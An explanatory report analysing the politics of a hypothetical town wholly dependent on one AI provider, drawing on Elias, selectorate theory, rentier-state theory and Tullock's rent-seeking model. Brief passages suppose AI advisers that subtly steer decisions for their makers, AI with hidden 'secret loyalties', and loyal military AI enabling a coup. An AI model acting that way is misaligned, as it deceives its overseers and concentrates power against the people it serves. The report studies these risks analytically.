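# Political dynamics among people wholly dependent on a single AI provider

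## What it means to depend on one AI provider for everything

Dependence on a single AI provider is a hypothetical condition in which nearly all of a population's income, goods and services come from one AI system, or from whoever controls it. Writers on AI and political power take the possibility seriously because AI may come to do most paid work more cheaply than people can, and very few organisations might own the systems that do it. The political question is how people and the provider would then treat each other. The provider might neglect people. They might compete for its favour, take an income and keep quiet, or go on acting like citizens and customers, who can complain, vote and leave.

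Kelby, a town invented for this report, has 40,000 residents and a harbour. One AI system grows its food, runs its clinic, repairs its houses, teaches its children and pilots its ferry. Some residents still work, but nobody will pay them, because the system does the same job better for almost nothing. Every household gets a flat, medical care and a monthly credit. Nearly everyone would like one of the forty houses on the hill above the harbour.

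The *provider* in Kelby is the AI system and the organisation that runs it. The *controller* is the person, group or AI that decides what the provider gives to whom. The residents are *dependents*, meaning their material welfare comes from the provider and they have no comparable source elsewhere.

### Who the controller is

The controller could be a company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes one way this could happen, in which AI becomes so much a part of daily life that people need it to take part in society, while a handful of corporations control access to it. Kelby would then answer to a board of directors, which would answer to shareholders who may never have seen the harbour.

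A government could hold the same position, either by owning the system or by taxing the firm that does and distributing the proceeds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy onto the state, which is a reason to doubt that the second arrangement would solve the problem of company control. A state funded by taxing its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative, but one that distributes AI wealth does not, and it gains economic leverage over the people it pays.

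The AI itself might also decide. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate often focuses on power passing to a small group of humans, and they think it could equally pass to AI systems, some of which might in effect own themselves. This could happen without anyone planning it, because AI work may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. For example, a hypothetical board in Kelby approves ten thousand allocations a day on the system's advice and has never refused one. The board is formally in charge, but the better test of who controls Kelby is who would prevail if the board and the system disagreed.

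A human controller has limited time, relatives, vanity and rivals, and a resident can try to exploit any of these. Because one person can hear only so many petitions, access becomes valuable, and *brokers* appear who have access to the controller and use it to bargain with people who have none. An AI controller could hear all 40,000 residents at once, and it is unclear whether praise or company would influence it. What it rewarded would depend on how its makers trained it, perhaps in ways they did not intend. Residents also could not count on outliving it. In *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that human dictators die, whereas a government run by AI could preserve a leader's values permanently.

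### One provider, or AI in general

People can depend on AI without depending on any one provider. If three rival providers served Kelby and a household could switch between them in an afternoon, each would have a reason to treat that household decently. A dependent's *outside option* is what they could get by leaving. The essay series The Intelligence Curse uses the same idea to explain why Silicon Valley companies do their engineers' laundry, since the perk might keep an unhappy engineer from going to a competitor.

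Competition among suppliers only helps people who have something to spend, though. If all of Kelby's credit comes from one treasury, whoever runs that treasury still controls the money, even with three competing grocers. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear could also happen without a monopoly. Once the economy and the state can run without people's labour and thinking, people lose leverage no matter how many firms sell the AI that replaces them.

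The world of late 2026 is very different from Kelby. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to build the leading models, and open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, trail theirs by some months. Most people still live on wages. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century, and Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. The access restrictions of June 2026 affected the use of AI models but not anyone's access to food.

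### Five features that could vary

Two towns that fit the description of Kelby could have quite different politics, depending largely on the controller's *discretion*, meaning its freedom to give more to one person than to another without following a published rule. A benefit given this way is a *favour*. Charm may be the only thing that works if a housing officer fills the hill houses on personal judgement, but it is useless if Kelby fills them by lottery. Republicanism, a school of political philosophy unrelated to the American party, treats this as a question of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its central value as political liberty, understood as independence from arbitrary power. Even with a published rule, a controller who can rewrite the lottery next month still has discretion. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise is hard to believe because whoever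 made it can later break it unpunished.

Some outside options are better than others. Being able to take a ferry to a town with a different provider is much better than having only a potato patch to fall back on, but even the patch sets some limit on how badly the controller can treat the person who owns it.

The residents' position also depends on whether the controller needs anything from them. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt. AI could weaken both reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the second in relation to dictators, who have so far needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. AI that follows the dictator's commands could do those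 jobs instead.

Residents who can act together are in a stronger position than 40,000 people who petition one at a time. Their ability to do so depends partly on where they get their information. Hadshar worries that AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, leading people who consult them to misjudge their own interests. But coordination gives residents little leverage if the controller needs nothing from them. If everyone in Kelby went on strike, the ferry would still leave on time. Hadshar makes the same point about a fully automated economy and military, where strikes and uprisings would lose their power because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert.

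The last feature is whether the things people want are scarce by nature. The system can always bake more bread, but it cannot put everyone on the hill or give everyone higher rank than their neighbours. In a comment exchange on the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), one participant expected that, if humans kept control, extreme abundance would meet material needs and most selfish wants that do not depend on outranking others. The reply agreed, provided culture and politics also went on opposing arbitrary despotism. *The Intelligence Curse* is gloomier. It argues that abundance, however great, is finite and someone must allocate it. Even in the good case, which it likens to a much richer and more static Norway, the only realistic ambition left is "local social and political games".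 If that is right, people in Kelby would still compete for places on the hill and for rank, even with plenty of everything else.

### Well fed and without a say

*Disempowerment* here means the loss of people's ability to influence decisions that shape their lives, whatever their income. Kulveit and colleagues use the word slightly more broadly, to include losing command over resources. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual disempowerment summary* illustrates it with a visitor to 2040 who finds abundant money and delightful AI companions, then slowly realises that people have no real power to do anything.

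Suppose a retired electrician in Kelby eats well, has a warm flat and can see a doctor the same day. The controller decides to close the school and teach every child at home. She objects, but she has no vote that binds the controller, no work to withdraw and no other supplier to turn to. She still gets the same food, housing and medical care. Republican philosophers would call her unfree even if the decision was kind and sensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think freedom means having no master, "even a benevolent and protective despot". Some people will think she has lost less than that. Hadshar lists material abundance among the reasons why a future of concentrated power might still turn out all right, but doesn't find the argument particularly compelling.

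*Capture* means making an institution, or the provider's decisions, serve a narrow group. Suppose a few friends of the housing officer get the rule for the hill houses rewritten so that "civic service" counts, then arrange to be the people who certify it. The electrician keeps the same flat and credit, but the town's best houses now go to a clique. Hadshar describes a larger fictional case, in which a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a US government council and also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's models forecast economic collapse and the proposal fails.

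The two conditions can come apart. A town with scrupulously fair rules that no resident can change has disempowered people and no capture.

### Courts, selectorates and rentier states

There is no real Kelby to study, so writers reason from places where many people depended on one source. In a *court*, people gain or lose by their standing with one ruler and compete for it. The standard example is Versailles under Louis XIV. Elias's *The Court Society* showed that rank, not income, dictated what courtiers spent, and that etiquette eventually constrained the king as well. According to *From Week 3*, a University of Oregon teaching summary of the book, French nobles had once measured one another by lineage, wealth and power in their home provinces. After they came to depend on the king for income and prestige, closeness to him mattered most, and the ruinous cost of life at court made them even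 more dependent. Kelby resembles Versailles in its high discretion, poor outside options and inherently scarce prizes. The comparison is limited because courtiers were a small elite, while everyone in Kelby is dependent.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the *selectorate* as the people who have an institutional say in choosing leaders. The leader draws a *winning coalition* from this group, the smallest set of supporters who can keep the leader in office. Leaders with small coalitions tend to reward those supporters privately, while leaders with large ones put more into policies that benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita explained at Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022) that the theory also covers corporations, with shareholders as the voters. It is therefore well suited to analyzing how many residents,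 if any, the controller of an AI company that feeds a town needs.

A *rentier state* lives mainly on *rent*, which is income from owning a scarce asset such as oil rather than from work or taxes on work. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, traces the current meaning to Mahdavy in 1970 and a tighter definition to Beblawi in 1987, in which foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly, and only a few people help generate them. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik, 2017) explains the theory that such a state has little need to tax, so it escapes much of the pressure to account for itself, and it can buy consent through patronage or suppress dissent. Malik warns that this account is very general and misses much local history. The theory fits Kelby because the controller's wealth does not come from the residents' work. It fits less well because oil runs out and requires workers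 to pump it and buyers abroad, whereas Kelby's provider might need neither workers nor customers.

### What the four views predict

This material has led to four views of how dependents would behave. They can overlap, since one town could placate everyone with bread and still run a court for the hill houses.

According to the first, dependence turns people into courtiers. Woodhouse writes in *You Will Eat The Bugs* that most people will "compete for the favor of those elites" by offering human company, menial service or some other form of subordination. If so, residents of Kelby would study the housing officer's tastes and invite him to dinner.

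A second view, which follows from selectorate theory, is that only the controller's essential supporters matter. The handful of engineers who could shut the system down would bargain with the controller and stay loyal in return for private rewards. Other residents might try to join them. The electrician, who is outside that group, would gain little by flattering anyone.

The rentier comparison suggests two further outcomes. The controller may keep residents out of politics by paying them the credit, or may neglect them, leaving them to scrape by or revolt. The Intelligence Curse gives Oman as an example of the first outcome and Equatorial Guinea as an example of the second. Both countries had similar resource income per head and a long-ruling autocrat, but Oman expanded public services rapidly while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor. Explaining both cases requires a further account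 of when a ruler pays.

The fourth view is that rules, rival providers and personal AI (systems that work for the individual who uses them) keep people independent. Residents would vote, sue, organise and switch supplier, roughly as people do now. Hadshar worries about concentrated power but gives several reasons why it might stay spread out. Commercial competition could keep putting better models in consumers' hands, ordinary regulation might redistribute the gains, and the people who hold power today, including voters and the press, will try hard to keep it. On this view, a Kelby with a single controller might never come about, and if it did, a resident who unfairly lost a hill house would hire a lawyer or ask her own AI to act as one.

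## The view that dependence turns people into courtiers

Courtiers compete for favour because one ruler controls most of what they want and can give it to any of them. The nobles Elias described in *The Court Society* lived this way, but earlier generations had held their own estates and had their own armed men, so a king who wanted to fight a war had to ask for their help.

The sociologist Elwell, in *Norbert Elias*, explains the nobles' fall through what Elias called the monopoly mechanism. When several lords of roughly equal strength fight over land, some lose and end up living off the winners, who then fight each other. Eventually a single holder may be left who hands out every opportunity, and by then the free knights have become courtiers. The growth of a money economy favoured kings, who could tax trade to hire soldiers, and massed infantry with firearms could beat a few nobles on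 horseback. According to Šņitņikovs's *Bureaucratization in the Civilizing Process* (2011), the nobles became less important militarily and more dependent on the king's favour, and they moved to court to fill offices that were often useless.

The French nobles became courtiers while the king needed them less and less as soldiers. Their case counts against the view that people stop courting a ruler who no longer needs their work.

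### Rank that everyone could see

According to the University of Oregon summary, Louis XIV's daily ceremonies showed nobles who was in favour and who was out. These included his getting up (the *lever*), his walks in the park and his going to bed (the *coucher*). The duc de Saint-Simon, whose memoirs Elias used, recalled that Louis would name one man each evening to hold a candlestick while the king undressed, although the room was already well lit. Louis gave up nothing by granting this honour, and courtiers kept count of who received it.

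Boonstra (2021), in *More than a single footnote*, notes that the nobles Elias described came to depend on financiers to pay for the lifestyle that gave them prestige. Elias's one footnote to Tocqueville quotes a nobleman who complained in 1755 that nobles were being ruined despite their privileges, while commoners took over their wealth.

Rivalry among his subjects also made the king stronger. Elias called this the royal mechanism, and Linklater and Mennell (2010), in *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process*, describe it as a balance between the nobility and the bourgeoisie, the urban middle class. While armed nobles were the main threat to the crown, kings protected the towns. Towards the end of the old regime, when the bourgeoisie was rising, kings supported the nobles instead. Each side needed the king as long as it feared the other. The royal mechanism concerns whole classes, but Louis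 handled individual courtiers in much the same way.

Šņitņikovs draws on the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who argued that a ruler who governs by balancing rivals has to be somewhat unpredictable, able to raise some families and disgrace others on personal grounds. Under a fixed rule, the favoured family could relax and the disgraced one might give up. By the same reasoning, a housing officer in Kelby who enjoyed being courted would have a motive to keep the rule for the hill houses vague, even if a clear rule would save him a lot of work.

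Courtiers adapted by learning self-control. Elwell contrasts the knight, who succeeded through strength and skill in combat, with the courtier, who had to restrain himself and put the prince's wishes before his own. According to van Krieken's *Towards process-figurational theory in organization studies* (2018), people at court also began to watch themselves and one another more closely. He quotes Elias's view that modern companies have the same "rivalries for status", and superiors who exploit them, though contracts and formal procedures make these less visible. But an employee can usually resign, which was much harder for a duke with debts and no other source of rank.

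*The Court as a Meeting Point* (Duindam 2018) reports that specialists on the French court have questioned Elias's evidence and main conclusions. But the incentive to compete can be worked out without relying on Versailles.

### What a contest for favour costs

In economics, rent seeking means spending resources to get a larger share of existing wealth instead of producing more. Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) models it as a simple contest. Several equal rivals spend resources to win a prize worth V, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent.

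A rival who spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

It pays to keep spending until one more credit adds exactly one credit to expected winnings, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n identical rivals, Y is (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives the amount that each one spends,

x = V(n − 1)/n²,

and all of them together spend V(n − 1)/n.

Suppose Kelby's controller has a grant of 100 credits to give to one household. If two households compete for it, each spends 25 credits' worth of money or time, for a total of 50. If ten compete, each spends only 9, but the total rises to 90. The spending may be on dinners, gifts, volunteering or hours in a waiting room. The controller receives some of it and the rest is wasted. On average, each of the ten comes out one credit ahead. They would all do better if they agreed to stop and let the controller draw lots,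 but a household that stopped alone would have no chance of winning.

Dependence raises the value of winning. If the losers could take the ferry to another town and receive 60 credits there, winning in Kelby would be worth only 40 credits more than losing, and people would compete less. Paying part of the grant by formula has a similar effect, since people gain nothing by competing for money they will receive anyway.

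| Situation | Credits at stake | Each household spends | All households spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Ten rivals | 100 | 9 | 90 |
| Ten rivals, and losers can get 60 elsewhere | 40 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Ten rivals, half the grant paid by formula | 50 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Ten rivals, the whole grant paid by formula | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row holds only if households cannot influence the formula or their place in it. An equal share for everyone would meet that condition, but the "civic service" rule for the hill houses would not, because people would court whoever certifies the service. People also have reason to court the controller if the controller can change the formula later.

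In the model, how many people join the court depends on the price of entry. A household's average profit from competing is V/n², so it falls quickly as more rivals arrive. If an introduction to the controller costs 4 credits before the real spending starts, the fifth household only breaks even and a sixth would lose money. Most of Kelby's 40,000 residents would therefore not compete, even though they depend on the controller just as much as the five households that do. A town with many prizes would have more courtiers, but the strongest version of the court view, in which nearly everyone becomes one, requires cheap access as well as dependence.

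### Why praise gets more extravagant

Courtiers can also give up their dignity. The political scientist Xavier Márquez coined the term "flattery inflation" for the increasingly extravagant praise that results, and *Flattery inflation* (Farrell, 2025) sets out his explanation. For example, Romanian public figures called Nicolae Ceaușescu "the Giant of the Carpathians", and officials around Kim Jong-il claimed that he could teleport to avoid American satellites.

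Whether anyone believes such things matters little. Saying them in public makes a person look ridiculous to everybody except the leader. This is useful evidence of loyalty, because someone quietly keeping options open with the leader's rivals would want to protect their own reputation.

The process starts when everyone knows that the leader rewards praise and punishes its absence. In Rafael Trujillo's Dominican Republic, painters who flattered the dictator did well, while newspaper columnists who failed to mention his achievements could be attacked in anonymous letters, some of which Trujillo wrote himself. Once everybody praises the leader, ordinary praise no longer sets anyone apart, so an ambitious official goes further and the others have to match it. In Kelby this might begin with thank-you notes to the housing officer. Once every applicant sends one, somebody who wants to stand out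 will do more, such as write a song.

This can happen without total dependence. Farrell's example is a US cabinet meeting in August 2025, where the envoy Steve Witkoff told Donald Trump that he was the finest candidate ever for the Nobel Peace Prize. Cabinet members can find other work, but like the dictators' officials, they have a leader whose personal approval is worth a lot. Dependence on a single provider would make that approval worth more.

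### Why a ruler might hire the less able candidate

Flattery would be less of a problem if rulers ignored it and promoted the most capable people. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) give a reason why rulers often don't. In their model, a ruler needs an adviser, whom an enemy may try to recruit into a plot. A competent adviser is better at judging whether the plot will succeed, and so whether he would gain by betraying the ruler.

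If half of all plots succeed and failed plotters die, an able adviser who can tell which plots will succeed joins only those. A mediocre adviser can't tell, so any plot he joins carries an even chance of death, and he stays loyal. The ruler gets worse advice from him but has less reason to fear him. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to give up competence for loyalty. They add that a dictator cannot credibly promise to spare an adviser who plots and fails, and they offer this commitment problem as one reason democracies tend to have more talented people in government.

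AI could change this trade-off, because a controller whose systems were both capable and obedient would not have to choose between the two for the work those systems did. The few remaining human posts could then go to friends and flatterers with almost no loss of performance. This is an inference from the model, which concerns human advisers, and it assumes the controller can trust the systems. Hadshar warns of AI with "secret loyalties", which would seem to behave as intended while serving another person or small group. A controller who could not rule that out would still have to worry about the loyalty of the people who trained the AI.

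### How insiders capture a ruler

A ruler surrounded by people who want something from him has trouble learning the truth. In an interview with Victoria University of Wellington, Márquez said that leaders get into difficulty when they can no longer tell real supporters from sycophants. He saw a fair amount of evidence that Vladimir Putin had received bad information about the war in Ukraine from people reluctant to tell him it might go badly, though he acknowledged that they may have believed their own advice. Some long-serving leaders see through the praise. Márquez recalled Mao advising Ho Chi Minh not to trust people who told him "Long Live Ho Chi Minh".

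A ruler who is sceptical of praise can still be manipulated by the people who control access. Duindam points out that even lower-ranking servants at European courts could use their closeness to the prince to get benefits for their friends. Many kings left the business of ruling to advisers and domestics, and even formidable ones were vulnerable in youth and old age. If Kelby's controller receives a thousand petitions a week and reads only the twenty that a secretary passes on, the secretary in effect refuses the other 980. Residents will quickly learn this and start seeking the secretary's favour. The secretary has then become a broker, and if the same few families always get through, those families have captured the controller's decisions without giving any orders.

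Hadshar's fictional US council, whose AI advisers come from the company Apex AI, has the same weakness. By 2035, systems controlled by the executives of Apex and its partner company draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options, and determine what information the other members see. The executives could seize control of the council but don't need to, because thousands of small nudges already align every major decision with their wishes. Software that sorted documents for every member at once would be harder to notice than a royal secretary, who might get tired or boast about his influence, and it would leave fewer witnesses.

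### From Versailles to the council

Nobody seems to have set out the complete court argument for AI, from dependence through rivalry and flattery to capture. Woodhouse comes closest to its conclusion, predicting that most people will compete for the favour of an elite. Hadshar comes closest to describing the setting, in a scenario where, by 2032, unemployment is rising and the council commands an AI workforce in the hundreds of millions. The council also controls most of what the government can tax and has the main say over how income is redistributed. Only people with direct connections to the council or the major AI companies can use the most advanced AI tools, while everyone else uses limited consumer versions.

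Hadshar does not say that people flatter council members to get these connections. That is an inference from the scenario, which has what a contest for favour requires: a valuable prize, few other places to get it, and entry that depends on whom one knows. People in that position would have good reason to cultivate a council member or a council member's cousin, and those who already had access could charge for introductions.

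Competing for a better AI system would probably also make matters worse than at Versailles, because the system might help its user win the next favour, whereas holding the candlestick helped only by impressing people. The system could write a more persuasive petition, work out which official was about to gain influence, and warn its user before a rival moved. Tullock's equal rivals would become unequal after the first round, and families favoured early could stay ahead for a long time. Nobody knows how large this advantage would be, since it depends on how far the consumer versions lag behind.

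Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised. It shows how connections could come to matter in an AI economy, but it is not evidence that they will. Hadshar notes that companies already deploy some models internally without releasing them to the public, which is a mild form of one part of the scenario.

### Would abundance remove the motive?

One objection is that courtiers fought over income and rank in a poor world, and people with everything they need would find better things to do. This is largely convincing for material goods. If the system can bake bread for everyone at almost no cost, being first in line for bread is worth almost nothing, and Tullock's formula predicts almost no spending on it.

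Positions of power, like the houses on the hill, stay scarce. The Mercatus Center's *Inter-Elite Competition and Institutional Destruction* gives the example of the United States, which has 435 representatives, 100 senators and one president however many people want the jobs. Status is scarce too. Henderson's *some status games are worth playing* gives the usual economic argument that when one person buys a bigger house to look successful, the neighbours feel pressure to do the same, and nobody gains rank. People without jobs would also have much more time to compete for power and status. If Kelby's residents value a free hour at half what a working person does, 9 credits' worth of effort will take up twice as many hours.

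Scarce rank does not by itself produce a court, though. Louis XIV's nobles had to compete at Versailles because the king controlled the kind of rank they cared about. The retired electrician in Kelby might care far more about winning the harbour regatta, and the controller doesn't decide who wins it. Henderson discusses the economist Roger Congleton's view that some status contests benefit people outside them, and a town could have plenty of these, in science, gardening or music. The court view is strongest where the controller hands out the prizes that people admire, or can decide that a prize no longer counts, and weak where people can get respect from one another.

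Frustrated people don't always become flatterers, either. The Mercatus Center text argues that when far more people want elite positions than can have them, some of the more ambitious and ruthless become "counter-elites" and attack the system. Ten disappointed applicants for the hill could write better songs next year or start a movement to abolish the housing office.

### Does a controller with AI need courtiers?

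The more serious objection is that kings tolerated courts because they needed people. Hadshar observes that large undertakings have always required large workforces, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which employs 1.5 million today. Their leaders had to persuade these people that the work was good, or at least acceptable, which a controller with an AI workforce would not need to do.

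Part of the answer is that a contest for favour starts with what the dependents need. The controller only has to possess something they want, have discretion over it, and be open to influence. A more general version of Tullock's model represents the last condition with a number, r, which measures how strongly effort sways the decision. For values of r up to 1, total spending is the basic model's figure multiplied by r. When r is 1, the ten households spend 90 credits, as before. When it is one half they spend 45, and when it is zero, as in a lottery, they spend nothing. The calculation doesn't include whether the controller needs the households, so a controller who merely enjoys their company could still have them competing for favour.

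The history of the French nobles partly supports this answer, because they competed harder for favour as their military usefulness declined. But Louis XIV still had a use for them, mainly, according to Šņitņikovs, as a counterweight to the growing power of the cities and the bourgeoisie. A controller whose machines ran the economy and the police might have no rival class to balance, and so might lose one of the main reasons to keep courtiers.

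Such a controller would also escape much of the pressure that, in Elias's account, eventually loosened royal power. As a monopoly grew, the monopolist needed more officials to run it, until he was almost as dependent on them as they were on him. Linklater and Mennell quote Elias's phrase for such rulers, "dependent on their dependents". Elias thought this dependence pushed monopolists to share the benefits more widely over the long run, as in the shift from absolute monarchy to democracy. If AI systems did the officials' work, this pressure would be much weaker. A court around an AI-equipped controller might therefore be more one-sided than Versailles, because courtiers could please the ruler without ever becoming indispensable.

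The objection does defeat the claim that a court must form. A controller who needed nobody and took no interest in anybody could pay everyone by formula or leave them with nothing, and flattery would achieve nothing either way. The court view holds only if people can sway the controller. A human controller could probably be swayed, at least by the few who could get a hearing, but it is far less clear that an AI making the decisions itself could be.

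## The view that only the controller's essential supporters count

A controller who ignores flattery may still have to reward the people who could remove him. Selectorate theory starts with those people. *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, is its fullest statement. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, so how they treat someone depends on whether that person's support helps them stay. All 40,000 residents of Kelby want something from the controller, but the theory focuses on the few, if any, whose support he needs.

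### How a leader keeps supporters loyal

The theory uses S for the number of people in the selectorate and W for the number the leader needs in the winning coalition. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives some examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to political prominence. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal suffrage, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

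In the model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2002, the leader can spend a budget on two kinds of goods. Private goods, such as bribes and state monopolies, go only to chosen supporters, while public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, benefit everyone. The leader keeps whatever is left. A challenger then offers to spend the whole budget on a coalition of his own, which must include someone from the leader's coalition. The leader falls if she has fewer than W supporters left and the challenger has at least W.

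The challenger has trouble making his offer believable. Each leader prefers some members of the selectorate to others, and a new leader learns which ones only after taking office. He then replaces many of the people who brought him to power with people he prefers. Potential defectors can't tell in advance whether he will keep them, so each has a W/S chance of a lasting place. The current leader has already chosen her favourites, and they can expect her to keep rewarding them.

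Suppose the budget is 1,000 credits a year, the selectorate has 1,000 members and the leader spends only on private goods. If ten supporters are essential, a challenger can offer them 100 credits each, but a defector has only a 1% chance of being an essential supporter later. If 500 are essential, the challenger can offer only 2 credits each, but a defector's chance rises to 50%.

To see what the leader must pay, let R be the budget and suppose that supporters value a credit next year at a fraction δ of a credit now. A loyal supporter who receives g every year has an income worth g/(1 − δ). If she defects, she gets R/W at once, and then a W/S chance of receiving g in each later year. She stays loyal if

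g/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + δ(W/S)·g/(1 − δ),

so the least the leader can pay her is

g = (R/W)·(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

This is a simplified form of the condition in the 2002 paper, which also covers public goods and assumes that each extra credit brings a little less satisfaction. With δ at 0.9, it gives these results:

| Essential supporters | Selectorate | Challenger offers each | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Leader must pay each | Leader keeps |
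|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 10.1 | 899 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 50% | 18.2 | 818 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 0.36 | 818 |

With ten essential supporters out of 1,000, the leader can beat an offer of 100 credits by paying each supporter about 10. If only twenty people could ever fill those ten places, each supporter could demand 18, because the challenger would have few others to choose from. Leaders therefore want a large selectorate, while their supporters want a small one. If ten engineers keep Kelby's system running, the controller could pay them less after training another thousand residents to do the job, even if none of those residents ever did it.

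The controller has to give impatient supporters more. If δ were 0.5, each of the ten would need about 50 credits, because they would value a secure income in later years less relative to the challenger's immediate offer.

### When public goods are the better bargain

The last row of the table leaves out the challenger's option of spending on a public good. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader can divide $1,000 equally among supporters or spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in society. Ten supporters would prefer the $100 each. A hundred would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good, and 500 would prefer it even more strongly. Supporters do equally well either way when there are 50 of them, so a leader who needs 500 has to consider public goods.

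A leader who provides public goods must spend more to keep supporters loyal, though. A supporter who loses her place under the challenger still has clean water and honest courts, so she risks much less by defecting. If the leader provides only public goods, the supporter risks nothing, and the leader must spend all 1,000 credits to match the challenger. Most leaders in the full model provide a mixture of public and private goods. As W grows, public goods take a larger share of the spending and the leader keeps less.

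The ten supporters in the first row settle for 10 credits a year, although the same budget could provide a public good worth 20 to each of them and to everyone else. A challenger could promise to provide it permanently, but they would have no reason to believe him, because once in office he would do best by paying ten people of his own about 10 credits each. This commitment problem keeps the leader in power even though nearly everyone would be better off if the challenger kept his promise.

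### People outside the coalition

The retired electrician in Kelby would get only the public goods that the controller had some other reason to provide. On the court view, she might write the housing officer a song, but if selectorate theory is right, she has a stronger reason to want a larger coalition, because whoever runs the town would then have to provide more for everyone.

Giving her a vote might not achieve this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders who want only to stay in office would choose rigged elections with universal suffrage, which increase S without increasing W. Each essential supporter then knows that many others could replace them. Even in real elections, the winning coalition can be smaller than it seems. In many Indian constituencies, they write, a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders need to satisfy only the patrons. If Kelby had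 eight districts and a patron controlled the vote in each, a controller who needed to win five districts would need the support of only five patrons.

The theory leaves some room for courtiers. When a thousand candidates are equally useful, the leader fills the coalition with the people she likes best. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this liking *affinity* and give friendship and shared ideology as examples of its sources. They don't model attempts to increase it. If dinners and praise could win affinity, candidates would have good reason to offer them. They would then compete for favour much as Tullock described, though the ten places would still be worth having only because the leader needed ten people.

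### Money that needs no workers

The 2002 model does not include revolutions. Smith added them in a formal model in 2008, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain the reasoning and test parts of it in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. A leader who fears an uprising can provide more public goods, so that fewer people want to rebel. Or the leader can take away what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call coordination goods, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication, which makes a rebellion harder to organise.

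Suppression usually has an economic cost, because people who can't easily communicate or organise are less productive. A leader who relies on taxes therefore loses some revenue, but very little is lost by a leader with "free resources", meaning revenue such as oil income or foreign aid that barely depends on the citizens' work.

For example, suppose Kelby's controller takes in 1,000 credits a year and the residents are close to revolt. Better services would calm them at a cost of 200 credits, while closing the local newspaper and banning meetings would cost 50 to enforce. If the controller's income came from taxing the residents' work, and these restrictions cut it by 30%, suppression would cost 350 credits, more than better services. If AI did all the work, the restrictions wouldn't reduce the controller's income, so suppression would cost only 50 credits.

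Suppression can also make the coalition smaller. Essential supporters lose their freedoms along with everyone else, so the leader has to compensate them, which is easier when there are few of them. More of their income then comes as private goods, and they have more to lose by defecting. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add that the remaining supporters become more willing to let the coalition shrink.

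A leader with unearned income may not always choose suppression. Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* finds that dictatorships with more nontax revenue also tend to have more social spending, which looks more like buying people off than suppressing them.

### How AI could shrink the coalition

Income from AI could free a controller from needing taxpayers, and AI soldiers, officials and engineers might remove the need for supporters as well. Hadshar describes how a small group with a large AI workforce might seize a government without any other human help. If developers trained military AI to be loyal to a particular official instead of to the rule of law, that official could use it to stage a coup without having to worry, as with a human army, that soldiers will refuse. But coups can already succeed with few active supporters. Hadshar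 notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

*Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of explanations for why democracies arose and lasted, puts more weight on the economy. It concludes that large-scale automation of labour and the possibility of rising inequality threaten democracies most, though it also considers military automation.

Replacing workers does not necessarily shrink W, however. If AI replaced every teacher and cook in Kelby, hundreds of people would lose their jobs, but W would change only if teachers and cooks had been able to bring down the controller. Replacing the five guards who hold the keys to the server hall might reduce W a great deal. Similarly, a firm can employ a million people when only a few dozen of them could unseat its chief executive. It could automate most of the other jobs without affecting the chief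 executive's hold on power.

### From a few supporters to none

As W falls towards one, each remaining supporter receives more. With the selectorate still at 1,000 and δ at 0.9, the formula gives each of ten supporters about 10 credits a year, each of five about 20, and a single essential supporter about 100, so the leader's total payment hardly changes. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) warns that AI booms in China and the United States could create a class of "kowtowing elites". A small W could have that effect if many people could fill a few very well-paid places. They would compete fiercely for those places, and almost everyone else would have no part in the competition.

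When W reaches zero, there is no one whose support a challenger could buy, so the controller no longer has a political reason to give anyone anything. The hill houses in Kelby might go to the controller's friends or stand empty. If one engineer were still essential, she would probably have the best house in town.

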